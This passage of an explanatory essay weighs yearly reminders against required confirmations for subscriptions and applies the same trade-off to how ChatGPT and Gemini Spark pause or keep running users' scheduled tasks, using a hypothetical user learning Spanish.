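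Since July 2025, California has required that subscribers get a yearly reminder of what they are paying for, how much it costs and how to cancel. The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for reminders about every six months, though the government postponed the start of the Act's subscription rules.

Whether a reminder or a required confirmation is better depends on D, the harm of wrongly stopping. Suppose 600 of 1,000 silent subscribers no longer want the service, and half of each group responds to a message. After a reminder, 300 people keep paying for a service they don't want. If the company cancels unless they confirm, 200 people lose a service they do want. If each unwanted subscription counts as 1 unit of harm and each wrong cancellation as 0.4, the reminder leaves 300 units and the confirmation leaves 80. Confirmation is therefore better for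 a streaming service that people can rejoin in a minute. If a wrong cancellation counts as 4, as it might with insurance or stored photographs, the confirmation leaves 800 units, and the reminder is much better.

### Scheduled tasks that nobody reads

AI assistants now face the same choice with users' standing instructions. ChatGPT can run a task every morning or watch for an event, and a completed run can use up part of the user's allowance even if it produces no update. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that inactive tasks may pause automatically. It doesn't define inactivity or say how long it must last, but users can resume a paused task from a list.

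The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* describes the rule differently, reporting that tasks pause if the user goes inactive. The difference would matter for someone like Ruth, who might use ChatGPT every day for her taxes but never read the Spanish exercises it prepares each morning. A rule based on her overall activity would keep the exercises coming, while one based on her use of the exercises could stop them.

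A bug report on OpenAI's forum, *Scheduled task paused automaticaly*, suggests that ChatGPT has at times counted unread results. The user's task checked a website each morning, but it kept pausing with the message "Too many unread executions", even though the user opened the notification and read the result in the chat every day. The user suspected that ChatGPT counted a result as read only if someone opened it in a separate panel. This is one person's account, but it shows how an assistant could mistake a daily reader for someone who had lost interest.

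Even results that really are unread may be weak evidence that the user has given up a goal. If Ruth asks an assistant to tell her when a Spanish class opens nearby, she has no reason to read forty reports that nothing has changed. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks partly avoid this problem by notifying the user only when something relevant happens, and they can stop when they reach a predefined end condition. Some tasks were also never requested. Connecting a bank account, for example, may automatically create a weekly finance update, and ignoring it would not be a sign that the user had given up a goal.

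Google's assistant Gemini Spark, by contrast, does not appear to pause a schedule when its results go unread. *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* lists several reasons a schedule might not run, such as reaching a usage limit, but does not list unread results. Schedules pause if the user turns Spark off or ends the subscription it requires. Otherwise, a user who stops reading the results would apparently have to pause or delete the schedule herself, so false persistence is the likelier error.

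Spark keeps each schedule with the larger task it serves, and deleting that task's conversation also deletes its schedules. This is close to Khan and Lespérance's proposal that dropping a goal should also remove the plans adopted to achieve it. If Ruth's calls and exercises belonged to one task called "Learn Spanish", she could end them all at once, but she would still have to remember to do it.

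An assistant could settle much of this when it takes the instruction. In January, when Ruth asked for a partner every Tuesday, it could have asked what to do if she missed three calls in a row. She was already talking to it about Spanish, so answering would have taken little effort, and nobody was better placed to weigh a wasted call against the loss of a good partner. She might have told it to pause the calls, keep the course until the autumn and check with her in September. She couldn't have foreseen everything that would happen by May, but the assistant would at least have had her instructions for what to do when she started missing calls.
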